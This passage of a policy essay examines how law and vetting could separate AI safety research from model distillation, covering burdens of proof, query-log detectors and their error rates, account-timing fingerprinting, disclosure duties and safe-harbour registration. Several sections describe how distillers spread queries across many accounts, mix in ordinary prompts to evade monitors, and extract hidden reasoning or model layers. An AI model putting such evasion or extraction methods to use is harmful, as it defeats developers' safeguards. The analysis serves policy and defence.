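There is also little precedent. Hsieh, in *A Bridge Between Copyright and Patent Law*, asks why litigants so seldom use the Act. In one of the few other cases, the chip maker Clear Logic also claimed that it had been reverse engineering, but a jury awarded its competitor Altera about $36 million, according to Mondaq's *Rare Decision on Semiconductor Chip Protection Act*.

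### Who has to prove the purpose

Rauch (1993), in *The law on reverse engineering*, drew the lesson from AMD's defeat that a copier must prove it added some innovation and must produce a paper trail. The copyright exemptions also put the burden of proof on the defendant. In a US civil case, the party with that burden generally has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

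Who has to prove the purpose can decide the case. Suppose the Toronto university that distils a commercial model for research has a sensible research plan, but one of its doctoral students has since joined a start-up that sells a similar model, and the jury cannot decide whether the project was ever really about safety. The university loses if it has to prove its purpose, but wins on the same evidence if the model's owner has to prove that the purpose was to compete.

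A "solely" requirement that puts the burden of proof on the researcher is very demanding, because the researcher has to rule out every other motive. A university with a public grant and no product can usually do this. A competitor's safety team probably can't, even if it is honest, because its employer always has a product that might benefit.

Putting the burden on the owner creates the opposite problem. The owner can see the queries in its logs, but the best evidence of purpose is in the other organisation's emails and training records. The owner has little chance of getting these from a laboratory in Shanghai, or from a company that didn't keep them. In a criminal case the government would have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so a plausible research label would protect a copier more than it would in a civil suit.

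A legislature could divide the burden of proof. The researcher would first have to produce some evidence of a research purpose from before the queries began, such as a test plan or an ethics approval. The owner would then have to prove that the stated purpose was false. Honest researchers would not have to prove that they weren't copying, and people who claimed a research purpose only after their accounts were closed would fail the first step. However, the rule would not catch a copier who wrote a convincing plan in advance.

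### Mixed motives

Courts would have to decide how much a second motive matters. Taken literally, "solely" would disqualify a professor who hoped the study would lead to a promotion. A court would probably ignore that motive, but it would find it harder to ignore a company's hope that a safety test would improve its next model. It could ask whether the organisation would have sent the same queries without the commercial aim. The joint tests of 2025 would probably meet that standard, since both companies ran them to publish the results. But in a disputed case, the evidence would come mostly from the organisation's own staff.

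The word "primarily" leaves unclear what should be measured. Suppose a rival laboratory sends a model 200,000 prompts, 120,000 for a safety evaluation and 80,000 to train its own product. Most of the prompts are for research, so the project as a whole might qualify for the exemption. But 80,000 answers are more than seven times as many as the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers used to improve Qwen. A copier could bring a training set under the exemption by running a larger safety evaluation alongside it and paying for the extra queries.

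Courts could prevent this by applying the test to each set of prompts separately. The 80,000 prompts would then fail. Separate tests don't help if the laboratory uses one set for both purposes, as it easily could with prompts about insecure code.

### Where a purpose condition still helps

A purpose condition is most useful for protecting people whose purpose is obvious. An independent red team has no model to improve, and a prosecutor or judge can see that without examining its motives closely. The condition also excludes anyone who copies openly, such as a start-up that advertises a model trained on Claude's answers.

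A purpose requirement is even more useful if researchers have to state their purpose before they start. If a company declares a safety study in March and trains its product on the answers in June, the declaration becomes evidence against it, and employees who know about the training can report a specific false statement. A declaration is easy to make, whether or not it is true, so its value depends on the chance that someone will later compare it with what the organisation did.

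Developers can enforce a purpose requirement more easily than courts can, because they do not have to prove a user's purpose. Anthropic could end OpenAI's general access while offering to keep access open for safety evaluations, and could end that too if the traffic did not look like safety testing. But it could also cut off a critic without proving misuse.

The most workable wording for a statute probably combines two of the three, requiring that the project be primarily research and that nobody use the answers to train a model that competes commercially with the teacher. The joint tests and the study of o1-mini would qualify, but the 80,000 training prompts would not. Because the second condition limits use, a company that trained its product on the answers would break it whatever it had intended when it sent the prompts. A court would not have to reconstruct the company's motives, although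 the teacher's owner would still have to discover the training.

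## Can purpose be inferred from how a model is queried?

A model's owner has little evidence of distillation except its own query logs until someone discovers the training itself. The Model Theft bill would let officials infer purpose from patterns in those logs, and developers already ban accounts on similar evidence. An owner can often tell from these patterns that many accounts are connected, or that a batch of queries is unlike ordinary chat. Distinguishing distillation from a large safety evaluation is much harder, because both are organised, repetitive and automated.

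### How many queries are too many

The exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February average fewer than 700 per account. Its September report gives the figures needed to calculate the same average for later campaigns.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, February disclosure | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 in all |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 in one day |
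| Zhipu, ten days of extracting Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,800, or 280 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270, or 13 a day |
| Moonshot, ten days of relaying its customers' requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56, or 6 a day |

The Zhipu average assumes that all of that traffic went through the 273 accounts.

A red team that sends 5,000 requests from one account in its own name exceeds all of these averages. A limit on queries per account would therefore stop the red team before it stopped the distillers, who can spread their requests over more accounts. Under a cap of 1,000 requests a day, the average Alibaba account could have continued unaffected on the campaign's busiest day, while the red team would have needed five days to send its requests.

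Total volume is a better sign, if the developer can link the accounts. It is hard to imagine a safety evaluation that needs 151 million exchanges, Alibaba's total over three months. But DeepSeek's campaign in the February disclosure came to only about 150,000, and a reasonable safety evaluation could need that many. For example, a team might put each of 500 dangerous requests into 30 different jailbreak wordings and send every version ten times because the model's answers vary.

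Distillers may also need far fewer exchanges than they have been collecting. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it gives no number. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, trained a student model on 3,000 questions and answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 10.4 points. The student had only 360 million parameters and lacked the skill to begin with, so the result is weak evidence of what a company like Alibaba would need.

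CNAS gives a rough comparison for a large model, citing an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that all the examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1 totaled 6.4 billion tokens (words and word-pieces). Lambert put the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure at 150 to 400 billion tokens. At that average length per exchange, 6.4 billion tokens would be 260,000 to 680,000 exchanges, and a distiller who wanted a single skill would presumably need only a fraction of them. A big evaluation and a small but useful distillation could therefore both take anywhere from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand queries.

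### Repetition and narrow focus

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that seems harmless by itself but arrives in tens of thousands of variations across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. It considers such repetition a hallmark of distillation.

Safety testers also send many near-identical queries. Someone testing whether a model gives worse medical advice to women has to send the same question many times, changing only the patient's sex. If the rest of the wording also varied, the tester couldn't tell whether the patient's sex caused a difference in the advice.

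A distiller often has more reason than a tester to vary prompts, since a student model usually learns more from varied examples. A filter that flags repetitive prompts might have missed the lab that tried more than 12,000 different ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, at least until the lab began its larger campaign.

A narrow focus is more informative about purpose, depending on the subject. A red team that asks for drug recipes, or tests how a chatbot responds to suicidal users, collects many refusals and little that would improve a rival's coding model. An owner who sees such queries has fairly good reason to believe that the tester is doing research.

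The owner loses that reassurance when the evaluation covers hacking or autonomous AI agents, because testers then want the most capable behaviour they can get from the model.

Khilar tested what a developer can learn from the topics of queries alone. Khilar's monitor converts each query into numbers that represent its topic, then looks for groups of accounts whose topics differ from the previous month's traffic in the same way. The test used about a million messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, with some of the users replaced by 50 simulated distillers.

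Khilar designed one version of the monitor to catch machine-generated training questions. It flagged them in 79% of weeks, but it flagged mathematics questions written by people in 94%. Khilar then simulated honest customers who evaluated the model by running the GSM8K problems from three or ten accounts. They set off the alarm in 79 to 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did.

The monitor therefore detects "coordinated topic shift, not extraction", in Khilar's words. The honest customers in this experiment were running a mathematics benchmark, but a safety evaluation would probably set off the alarm too, since questions about poisons or malware differ from ordinary chat at least as much as mathematics questions do.

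### Accounts that work together

Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts partly through identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) shows how much a provider can learn from timing alone, without reading any prompts.

Suppose a distiller runs eight copies of a program, called workers, that share 40 accounts. Each worker sends a request, waits for the full answer, and then sends its next request from the next account on a shared list. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and they tend to be neighbours on the list, so the activity moves through the accounts in order. Forty unrelated customers would not take turns like this. Other ways of sharing accounts leave different patterns.

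The method works best when the provider already knows some of a group's accounts. Starting from a fifth of a group, Khilar ranked the service's other accounts by how likely they were to belong to that group. After 20 minutes of traffic, an account from the group ranked above an unrelated one 92 to 100% of the time, across several kinds of group. The method also found two apparent resellers, with 46 and 56 accounts, in recorded traffic from a commercial service.

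One group in the experiments was a simulated legitimate company that used ordinary routing software to spread its work over ten accounts. Khilar included it because "it looks exactly like a campaign", and the method linked its accounts too. The last result listed in the paper's abstract is a warning: "Timing shows that accounts share machinery, not why."

A provider can also run an experiment by delaying the end of randomly chosen answers to one account by a fraction of a second and checking whether requests from another account then start late. If they do, the same worker is probably using both accounts. Because the provider chose the delays at random, it can calculate exactly how likely a match would be by chance. But even a certain match proves only that the accounts share an operator.

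Safety testers can have legitimate reasons to use several accounts, such as a limit on queries per account. Most of them could register those accounts to a real organisation, so false identities and stolen cards are much stronger evidence of abuse than coordination is. But this evidence of fraud doesn't establish the purpose of the queries, because a banned safety tester might also return under an invented name.

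CNAS thinks providers can tell adversarial distillation from legitimate distillation by combining four types of signal: the content of the prompts, the customer's identity, the network the requests come from, and behaviour over time. But it concedes that the proxy services behind the Chinese campaigns can defeat most of these signals, and that providers cannot reliably distinguish the resulting behaviour from normal use. Providers can still see the prompts, but distillation resembles evaluation most closely in its prompts.

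An honest researcher can look evasive as well. Services such as OpenRouter give customers access to many companies' models through one interface. CNAS notes that these services can present their own credentials to the developer instead of the customer's. A researcher comparing the safety of ten models has an ordinary reason to use one, but the developer may then see neither who the researcher is nor the full set of queries.

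### Activity around a launch

Quickly moving traffic to a new model is poor evidence of copying. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But a safety institute might move all of its traffic, because the dangers of a new model are the least understood.

Queries are more suspicious when their timing matches a launch by the company sending them, as Anthropic found with MiniMax. Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, then replayed its users' conversations through Claude to produce training data. According to Anthropic, most of these requests began just as the trial was ending. An independent red team has no launch of its own, so the timing of its queries can't match one.

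But the owner has to know who is behind the accounts before it can compare the dates of their queries with a developer's launches, and a large developer is almost always preparing a new model. The timing of OpenAI's comparisons with Claude, shortly before the launch of GPT-5, fits both routine safety benchmarking and product improvement.

The Model Theft bill makes query patterns an even weaker sign of purpose. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, officials may consider whether the queries match the development of "another AI model", but the accused does not have to be developing that model. Since someone is always developing a model, the queries could match work in which the accused has no part.

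### What detectors get right and wrong

The published error rates can look reassuring. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a batch of 1,500 queries with a provider's past traffic. Software turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

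MMD² = average similarity within the batch + average similarity within past traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the batch resembles normal traffic, the three averages are about the same and the result is close to zero. The detector raises an alarm when the result is higher than 95% of the values from comparing normal traffic with other normal traffic.

The detector that Liu and colleagues tested caught every batch made up entirely of extraction queries, 93.7% of batches in which a tenth of the queries were for extraction, and 59% of those in which a twentieth were. It wrongly flagged only 0.3% of normal batches. But the normal queries came from WildChat and from standard research collections of questions, news and film reviews, and Liu and colleagues list no safety testers among the normal users.

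Khilar tried the same kind of test on whole weeks of chat traffic, aiming for false alarms in 1% of weeks, but got them in 11.6%. Ordinary users also form groups, for instance when hundreds of students face the same homework deadline or a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on who the honest users are as well as on the detector, so a rate measured on casual chat does not apply to people who test models for a living.

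Khilar's own detectors did better. On 17 weeks of traffic not used to design them, they caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. When the distillers mixed in ordinary prompts, the best detector still caught them in 50 to 96% of weeks. However, the 50 distillers made up at least 14% of the accounts observed. Khilar found no detector that a provider could use when their share was 2.5% or less, and 50 distillers among 100,000 accounts would be only 0.05%.

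Detection is also limited mathematically when honest users send the same kind of queries as distillers. Suppose some honest group does this in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. If the provider's detector catches a distiller with probability β, it must also flag the honest group with probability β, because their queries look the same. False alarms then occur in at least a share πβ of all weeks. Since πβ cannot exceed α, β is at most α/π.

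If safety evaluations that look the same as distillation campaigns take place in half of all weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of all weeks, it can catch at most 2% of those campaigns. Better analysis of the queries would not raise this limit. This is the worst case, since most evaluations will differ from distillation in some way, but it applies to the safety institute and the firm that send a model the same 50,000 pieces of code.

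Detectors can still make undetected copying less effective. In Khilar's experiments, campaigns that escaped every detector improved the student model at most 42% as much as an undisguised campaign did. A provider might reasonably run such a monitor for that reason alone, even if it cannot infer anyone's purpose from an alarm.

Developers can use information that the published detectors lack, such as payment records and network addresses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company puts its false-positive rate below 0.1% and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. These are Anthropic's own figures. The defences focus on attempts to extract Claude's hidden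 reasoning, which are narrower than distillation in general and probably easier to recognise.

Reuters does not report a separate rate for safety researchers. They are so few that the overall rate could stay below 0.1% even if the classifier flagged all of them. For example, if one customer in 10,000 were a safety researcher, flagging every one would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate.

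A developer might get better evidence by marking its model's answers. It could make the model slightly favour certain words in a secret pattern, then look for traces of that pattern in another model it suspects was trained on the answers. Finding traces would suggest that somebody had trained the second model on those answers, which query logs can't establish. It wouldn't reveal the purpose, because a model trained for a safety experiment, or one that had picked up marked answers from the public internet, could carry the same traces.

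### A worked example with invented numbers

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false accusations if few of the people it examines are guilty. Suppose 10,000 account holders say they are doing research, but 200 of them are extracting the model's capabilities. A detector that catches 90% of the extractors and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 honest researchers would flag 180 extractors and 490 researchers, so only 180 of the 670 flags would be right.

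Safety tests resemble extraction, so the detector might well wrongly flag honest researchers more often than other customers. Only the rate of wrong flags changes in the table.

| Honest researchers wrongly flagged | Extractors flagged | Honest researchers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 180 | about 10 | 95% |
| 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 20% | 180 | 1,960 | 8% |

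If Anthropic's rate of less than 0.1% also applied to researchers, a flag would be strong evidence. At 20%, more than nine in ten flagged accounts would belong to honest people. Nobody has published the real rate for safety testers, so outsiders can't tell which row is most accurate. A developer could measure this rate by running its detector on traffic from testers it already trusts.

### What a flag can justify

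Even in the 8% row, a flag justifies a closer look, because it raises the chance that an account belongs to an extractor about fourfold, from 2% to 8%. Asking the researcher for a test plan and an employer's name is a small burden on both sides.

A review can make accusations much more accurate if it uses different evidence. Suppose staff review the 670 accounts in the 5% row and correctly identify 80% of the extractors, but wrongly fail 5% of the honest researchers. That leaves 144 extractors and about 25 honest researchers, so roughly 85% of the remaining accusations are right. Running another classifier on the same prompts would help much less, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

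Suspension is harder to justify on a flag alone. In the 5% row, the company would cut off 490 honest researchers to stop 180 extractors. A short suspension might be reasonable when a campaign is taking millions of answers a day, as long as a person reviews the case quickly. A suspension lasting months could end a research project.

Developers can respond to suspected distillation with measures milder than closing an account. When classifiers identify a request to Anthropic's Fable model as distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told about the switch, according to a passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. A tester can't use that answer to measure Fable, but keeps the account and knows which results to discard.

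Other penalties are poorly suited to testers. *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, an ANI news agency report in The Tribune, lists account bans, usage caps and billing for blocked queries among Anthropic's measures against persistent abusers. A red team may need to send thousands of queries to find out which ones the company blocks.

A government sanction needs much more evidence. According to IAPS, officials can add a company to the Entity List if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. An alarm that is wrong nearly three times out of four would be a poor basis for that belief. Anthropic's accusations against the Chinese labs rest on more than such an alarm, but officials would still want evidence of what a lab did with the answers,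 such as training records or testimony from employees.

The Model Theft bill requires the government to examine the strengths and weaknesses of detection methods, but as part of the same 180-day assessment that identifies the attackers. Officials could therefore decide whom to accuse before they know how often the methods are wrong. Congress could require them to examine the methods first, and to include honest safety testers in that examination.

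## Do harm-avoidance and disclosure duties keep capabilities from leaving?

The harm-avoidance requirement in the security-research exemption protects people who might get hurt during a test, but probably not a developer whose model a rival has copied. Disclosure duties make researchers share the flaws they find, but someone copying a model may not find any. Limiting what researchers may later do with a model's answers or weights addresses copying more directly, although the model's owner still has to detect violations.

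### Whose harm counts

The Federal Register text requires researchers to work in an environment "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". A company is not an individual in ordinary legal usage, but a developer could argue that copying harms the public, for instance if a foreign military gets the student model. However, the condition concerns the place where the test happens, so someone who sends 50,000 prompts from a locked office and keeps the answers on a secure server has probably met it, whatever they do with the answers afterwards.

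The Librarian of Congress has protected commercial secrets elsewhere in the same regulation. Owners of 3D printers may break a lock that restricts which printing materials they can use, but not to access "design software, design files, or proprietary data". The security-research exemption has no such wording, which gives a court some reason to think that the exemption does not protect a developer's secrets.

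The Librarian considers commercial harm when deciding whether to grant an exemption, because the effect on the market for copyrighted works is one of the statutory factors. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, supporters of AI research argued in the 2024 proceeding that correcting a model's flaws would make it more valuable, while a lawyer for the opponents called market harm "a possibility". Once an exemption is in force, however, the harm condition gives a court no reason to consider how much commercial harm a particular research project caused a developer.

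Distillation probably doesn't breach the ban on facilitating copyright infringement either, since copyright rarely protects a model's answers. The Register of Copyrights also doubted that customers of a hosted model ever access the model itself, because other programs may relay their prompts and its answers.

The infringement condition may protect other people more than it protects the developer. If an image generator produced near-copies of film stills, a researcher who posted thousands of them could be helping others infringe the film studio's copyright. Someone who copied a whole phone app to obtain its model might infringe the copyright in the app's ordinary code, even if copyright didn't protect the weights.

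### A car in a garage and a model on a server

The original 2015 exemption required a "controlled environment", which is easy to arrange for a car because a researcher can disconnect it from any network and test brake failures in a garage. The computer scientists Felten and Halderman asked the Copyright Office to remove the whole condition, but in 2018 the Librarian removed only the word "controlled". The change was meant to make tests in live settings easier, though the security company Rapid7 (2018) pointed out that disabling a car on a highway would still not be allowed.

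An outside researcher can't test Claude in an isolated environment of their own, because Anthropic and its cloud providers control the servers. The researcher controls only the prompts, the account and the storage of the answers. A careful researcher can stay out of other customers' data and send requests slowly enough not to disrupt the service. These precautions don't prevent copying, because the answers leave the server as a normal part of the service. To prevent distillation, a legislature would have to regulate what the researcher does with the stored answers.

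The old wording fits an encrypted model on a phone much better, because the researcher can switch off the phone's connections and test the model on a bench with almost no risk to anyone. But a researcher who has decrypted the weights can copy them in minutes, so the developer can lose control of the whole model through a test that easily satisfies the harm condition. The loss is limited because a phone has only a few gigabytes of memory to spare, while Toner estimated that a leading model takes up several terabytes. A powerful laptop could hold a more valuable model than a phone can.

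The 2024 rulemaking did little to clarify how an exemption should treat devices with built-in models. The Register found that supporters had cited no research on such models, and she confined her analysis to hosted services. Researchers who want to examine weights can often download an open-weight model instead. A paper she quotes found that independent testing was concentrated on Meta's models because researchers could download them and didn't need accounts that could be closed. But testing Meta's models does not show whether the model on a particular phone is safe.

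### A limit on later use

US copyright regulations already contain conditions that apply after a digital lock has been broken. A university that builds a collection for text and data mining must use either security measures agreed with copyright owners or the measures it uses to protect its own highly confidential information. A museum that restores an abandoned video game under the preservation exemption may not make it available outside its premises. A library may lend preserved software electronically only if it has no notice that the borrower wants it for something other than private study, scholarship or research.

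These conditions apply mostly to institutions with buildings, staff and a reputation to lose, which makes them easier to enforce than a rule for anyone with an internet connection. They could still serve as a model for AI research. The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any bill:

> A researcher who relies on this exemption:
>
> - may train a model on the answers or weights obtained, but only as far as a dated study plan requires;
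> - may not use the answers, the weights or any model trained on them to build or improve a product or any model outside the study;
> - may share them only with people who are checking the results and have accepted these limits in writing;
> - must protect them as strictly as the researcher's institution protects its most confidential information;
> - must delete them within a year of publishing the results, or of ending the study without publishing, and sign a statement that no copies remain.

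The clause does not restrict general findings. If a safety team learned that keyword filters don't stop a dangerous trait from passing to a student model, it could tell its employer's product team. If teams couldn't share such findings, safety research would do little to make products safer.

The restriction on training is the weakest of these limits because the researcher decides what the study needs. A company could design a study of how a student model's coding ability improves with the number of training examples, and so justify collecting as many examples as it could afford. The bans on product use and transfer are more useful because they apply regardless of the study's size.

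### Applying the clause to two studies

Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and then deleted them. To meet the clause, they would only have had to add a signed statement. But deletion can make a result harder to check. Another team could normally check it by repeating the attack, but OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. OpenAI confirmed the result in this case, but a less cooperative owner might not. The year allowed before deletion gives independent researchers some time to check the result.

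Google would still have kept something of value under the clause. Its employees also learned the width of a gpt-3.5-turbo model, and they could not realistically be made to forget it. A drafter could extend the ban on product use to undisclosed technical details, but a breach would be hard to prove. If Google later built a model of the same width, it could say that its engineers had chosen the width independently.

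Under the clause, the researchers who used OpenAI's o1-mini as a teacher could still have trained and tested their student models and published the finding that the students had become less safe. They could not have put the students online for anyone to download, as machine-learning researchers often do. That is a real loss, because other researchers might have worked out why the students became less safe. Those researchers could get a copy to check the published results, but would need fresh permission or a new study to take the work further.

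Deletion would also prevent the original team from testing the student models against a jailbreak discovered two years later. A legislature could let researchers apply for more time, but if extensions were automatic, a company could keep a useful student model indefinitely by calling its research unfinished.

### How a breach would come to light

An employee might report that a product team had used the data, or the company might describe the training in a paper. If the developer marked its model's answers, traces of the marks in a rival's product would justify an investigation.

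A failure to delete the files is even harder to discover. Finding them proves a breach, but an empty disk doesn't rule out a copy elsewhere. The signed statement of deletion doesn't rule one out either, but like a declaration of purpose, it becomes evidence against a company that lied.

A company that treats the penalty as a business cost will gain from breaking the clause when

*G* > *p* × *L*

where *G* is what the data is worth to it, *p* is the chance of discovery and *L* is the loss if somebody does discover the breach. Suppose the data is worth $5 million and the chance of discovery is 5%. The loss would have to exceed $100 million to deter the company. If audits raised the chance to 50%, a loss of just over $10 million would be enough.

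Audits would therefore make the clause much more credible. An independent auditor could inspect the training records of any organisation that had used the exemption and also built models. A university with no product would have little to show, while Google or xAI would have to show the auditor, but not its competitors, some of its most sensitive records. Audits would do less to deter a laboratory in Shanghai that could keep the auditor out and ignore a US judgment. Its *L* could be close to zero, so a higher chance of discovery would hardly matter.

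### What disclosure reveals about a copier

Disclosure requirements come from security research, where a successful project usually finds a flaw that somebody needs to fix. Distillation aims to produce a better student model, so a distiller can succeed without finding a flaw to disclose. The firm that sends a teacher 50,000 pieces of code may only confirm what the teacher's developer already advertised, that the model is good at finding insecure code.

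| Duty | What the owner or the public may learn | How a copier could comply | What the disclosure could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the developer before testing | The researcher's name, accounts and planned number of queries | Submit a plausible plan and hide the later training | The timing and subject of the test, so the developer can prepare for it |
| Private report to the developer | The flaws the researcher chose to report | Report one flaw and keep quiet about the others, or report none | The method, if the developer must pass it to a government |
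| Publication | The teacher, the data and the student, as described in the paper | Publish a genuine study and give the data to a product team | Answers, weights or the method |
| Report to an authority | The reported flaws, which the authority can compare with other reports | Report selectively, as with a private report | The method, if the authority shares or exploits it |

The authority could require researchers to report even when they find nothing. An empty report after 50,000 queries might give the authority reason to ask where the answers went. But a safety evaluation that finds a model behaves well would lead to a similar report.

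A copier who finds flaws need not disclose the valuable ones. The lab that tried more than 12,000 ways to extract Claude's hidden reasoning could have reported one successful technique and used any others in its larger campaign. Anthropic would have had to find any other techniques itself to know the report was incomplete.

Publication reveals more, at least about people who describe their work honestly. Reuters knew about the Shanghai Jiao Tong study because the researchers had named the teacher and student models and given the number of examples. A company can still publish an accurate paper as cover, describing the study but leaving out the second copy of the data that it used in its next product.

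### Notice without a veto

Developers have good reason to want notice before a test. With notice, they can exempt known research accounts from automatic bans, set a limit that suits the study and compare the traffic with the plan. In the OpenAI case, the discussion before the attack kept the researchers from obtaining the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo.

Researchers worry that a company that receives the notice could refuse permission, delay its reply until the model was out of date or give the tester a better-behaved version. The U.S. Copyright Office describes a researcher who was banned by Midjourney, the maker of an image generator, after he first reported his results. He opened more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too without refunding his subscriptions. Other researchers ran only a small test of Baidu's chatbot Ernie because repeated failed jailbreaks led to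 account suspensions.

Neither example shows that a company used advance notice to block a test, but both show why a critic might hesitate to give notice. The Hacking Policy Council (HPC), a policy group, and a group of academics argued more broadly in their *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) that the many signatures on a letter about AI research showed that weak legal protection was likely to discourage such work. The signatures are good evidence that people are worried, but weaker evidence that they have abandoned projects.

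A notice requirement does not have to give the developer a veto. The problem with a veto is that, as the Register wrote in 2024, an exemption limited to tests authorised by the provider would be unnecessary. The encryption-research exemption is a more useful example, because researchers must try to get permission but do not automatically lose protection if the owner refuses.

For tests that depend on surprise, a researcher could file a dated plan with an independent body, which would keep it sealed until the test ended or the developer challenged the researcher's accounts. The developer then couldn't prepare a special version of the model for the test, and a copier caught without a plan couldn't claim to have been doing research.

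### What publication gives away

Safety researchers can usually make their point without publishing enough answers to train a model. Some papers in the Copyright Office's record leave out model answers, while others redact or shorten them. One gives seven examples, and another prints four complete answers in an appendix. By comparison, the Shanghai team used 10,750 examples to train its version of Qwen.

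The risk is greater when researchers publish the whole set of answers so that others can check their counts. Anyone can then train on the answers without opening an account or prompting the teacher. The sample clause would bind the researcher who posted the answers, but probably not a stranger who downloaded them. Researchers could avoid this by publishing the prompts and scores and giving the answers only to people who had agreed to the limits.

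Researchers should take similar care with weights they recover. Carlini and colleagues could explain their attack without publishing the layers they had extracted or the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which they withheld at OpenAI's request.

A method is harder to withhold because other researchers need it to test their own systems. Publishing a way to extract hidden reasoning could help a developer close the leak, but a rival could use it to collect training data in the meantime, so a condition requiring immediate publication would be a bad idea. Researchers need to be able to wait for a fix, but a developer shouldn't be able to block publication by never providing one.

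### China's two-day rule

A private report can also reach a government. China's rule on security flaws in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. Duan and Xie explain in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021) that companies must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days about flaws in the hardware and software they provide. A company that refuses to correct a breach can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000).

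The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* also describes this as a duty on vendors. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, treats the two-day deadline as current but says it applies to network operators.

Accounts differ more seriously about independent researchers. Duan and Xie say that outsiders are encouraged to report flaws to the ministry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) says that both companies and researchers must submit every flaw they discover. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) also write in *Sleight of hand* that researchers seem to have to report flaws in other companies' code. They note that Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after it failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used program that it did not own.

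Duan and Xie probably interpret the wording more accurately, since they set out the duties for each group separately. The Alibaba case suggests that a company that ignores the encouragement can still face consequences, at least if it works with the regulators.

According to Cary and Del Rosso, the ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency team, whose database is open to a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. Other organisations with access include a research centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a military contractor connected to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

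The evidence that the 2021 rule itself increased hacking is weaker. Microsoft reported that Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called this a "likely" result of the rule, but Cary and Del Rosso note that Microsoft had less than a year of data.

All of this concerns ordinary software, and it is unclear whether a jailbreak, or a trick that reveals a model's hidden reasoning, counts as a security flaw in a network product. Duan and Xie explain that Chinese law bars people who look for such flaws from giving unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the product's provider. If the rule covers jailbreaks and similar tricks, a researcher in Shanghai who found one in Claude could report it to Anthropic but not to a US government agency. If an American exemption required a report to such an agency, the researcher would have to choose between qualifying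 for the exemption and obeying Chinese law.

A careful American researcher could also accidentally trigger the two-day deadline. One paper in the Copyright Office's record describes "universal and transferable" attacks, which work on more than one company's model. If the researcher found such an attack on Alibaba's Qwen and reported it to Alibaba, the company might have to tell the ministry within two days. Chinese intelligence could then use the attack on Claude before Anthropic heard of it. A disclosure requirement should therefore let researchers warn every other affected developer, and give them time to fix the problem, before reporting to a company that must pass the details to a government.

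## Can vetting and controlled access do what legal conditions cannot?

Courts apply legal conditions after the fact, when they try to establish what someone did with a model. Vetting checks the researcher and the project before access is granted. It works well against strangers who open thousands of accounts, but poorly against a real institution that runs an honest study and later trains a product on the results. Controlled access, which limits what a researcher can take away, can stop that institution too, but it rules out some of the tests that a company's critics most want to run.

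### Registration, bans and appeals

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most detailed scheme, which asks AI companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to penalise their accounts, because researchers who lose access can't continue their work even if they are protected from lawsuits.

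A university in Toronto that wanted to find out whether a commercial model gives out drug recipes would go through these steps:

1. **Registration.** Before starting, the university files a form with the researchers' names, their API key, proof of their affiliation, the topic, the timeline and any subjects that would normally breach the company's usage policy.
2. **Review of a flagged account.** When the company's filters flag the account, its staff look for the form. If there isn't one, they can suspend the account. If there is, they consider whether the account belongs to a recognised research institution, whether the breaches match the registered topic and dates, and whether the researchers have broken the disclosure rules.
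3. **Suspension.** If the company still has concerns, it can suspend the account, but it then has to contact the university or the project's supervisor and give its reasons.
4. **Appeal.** The university can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who would decide within a fixed time such as 30 days. The company can also ask the head of the department whether the university stands by the work.

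This order avoids the main danger of protecting researchers from bans. If the people running all 3,500 accounts in Alibaba's campaign had claimed to be doing research, Anthropic could still have closed the accounts immediately because none had a form on file. But honest researchers may have to wait a month to get their accounts back.

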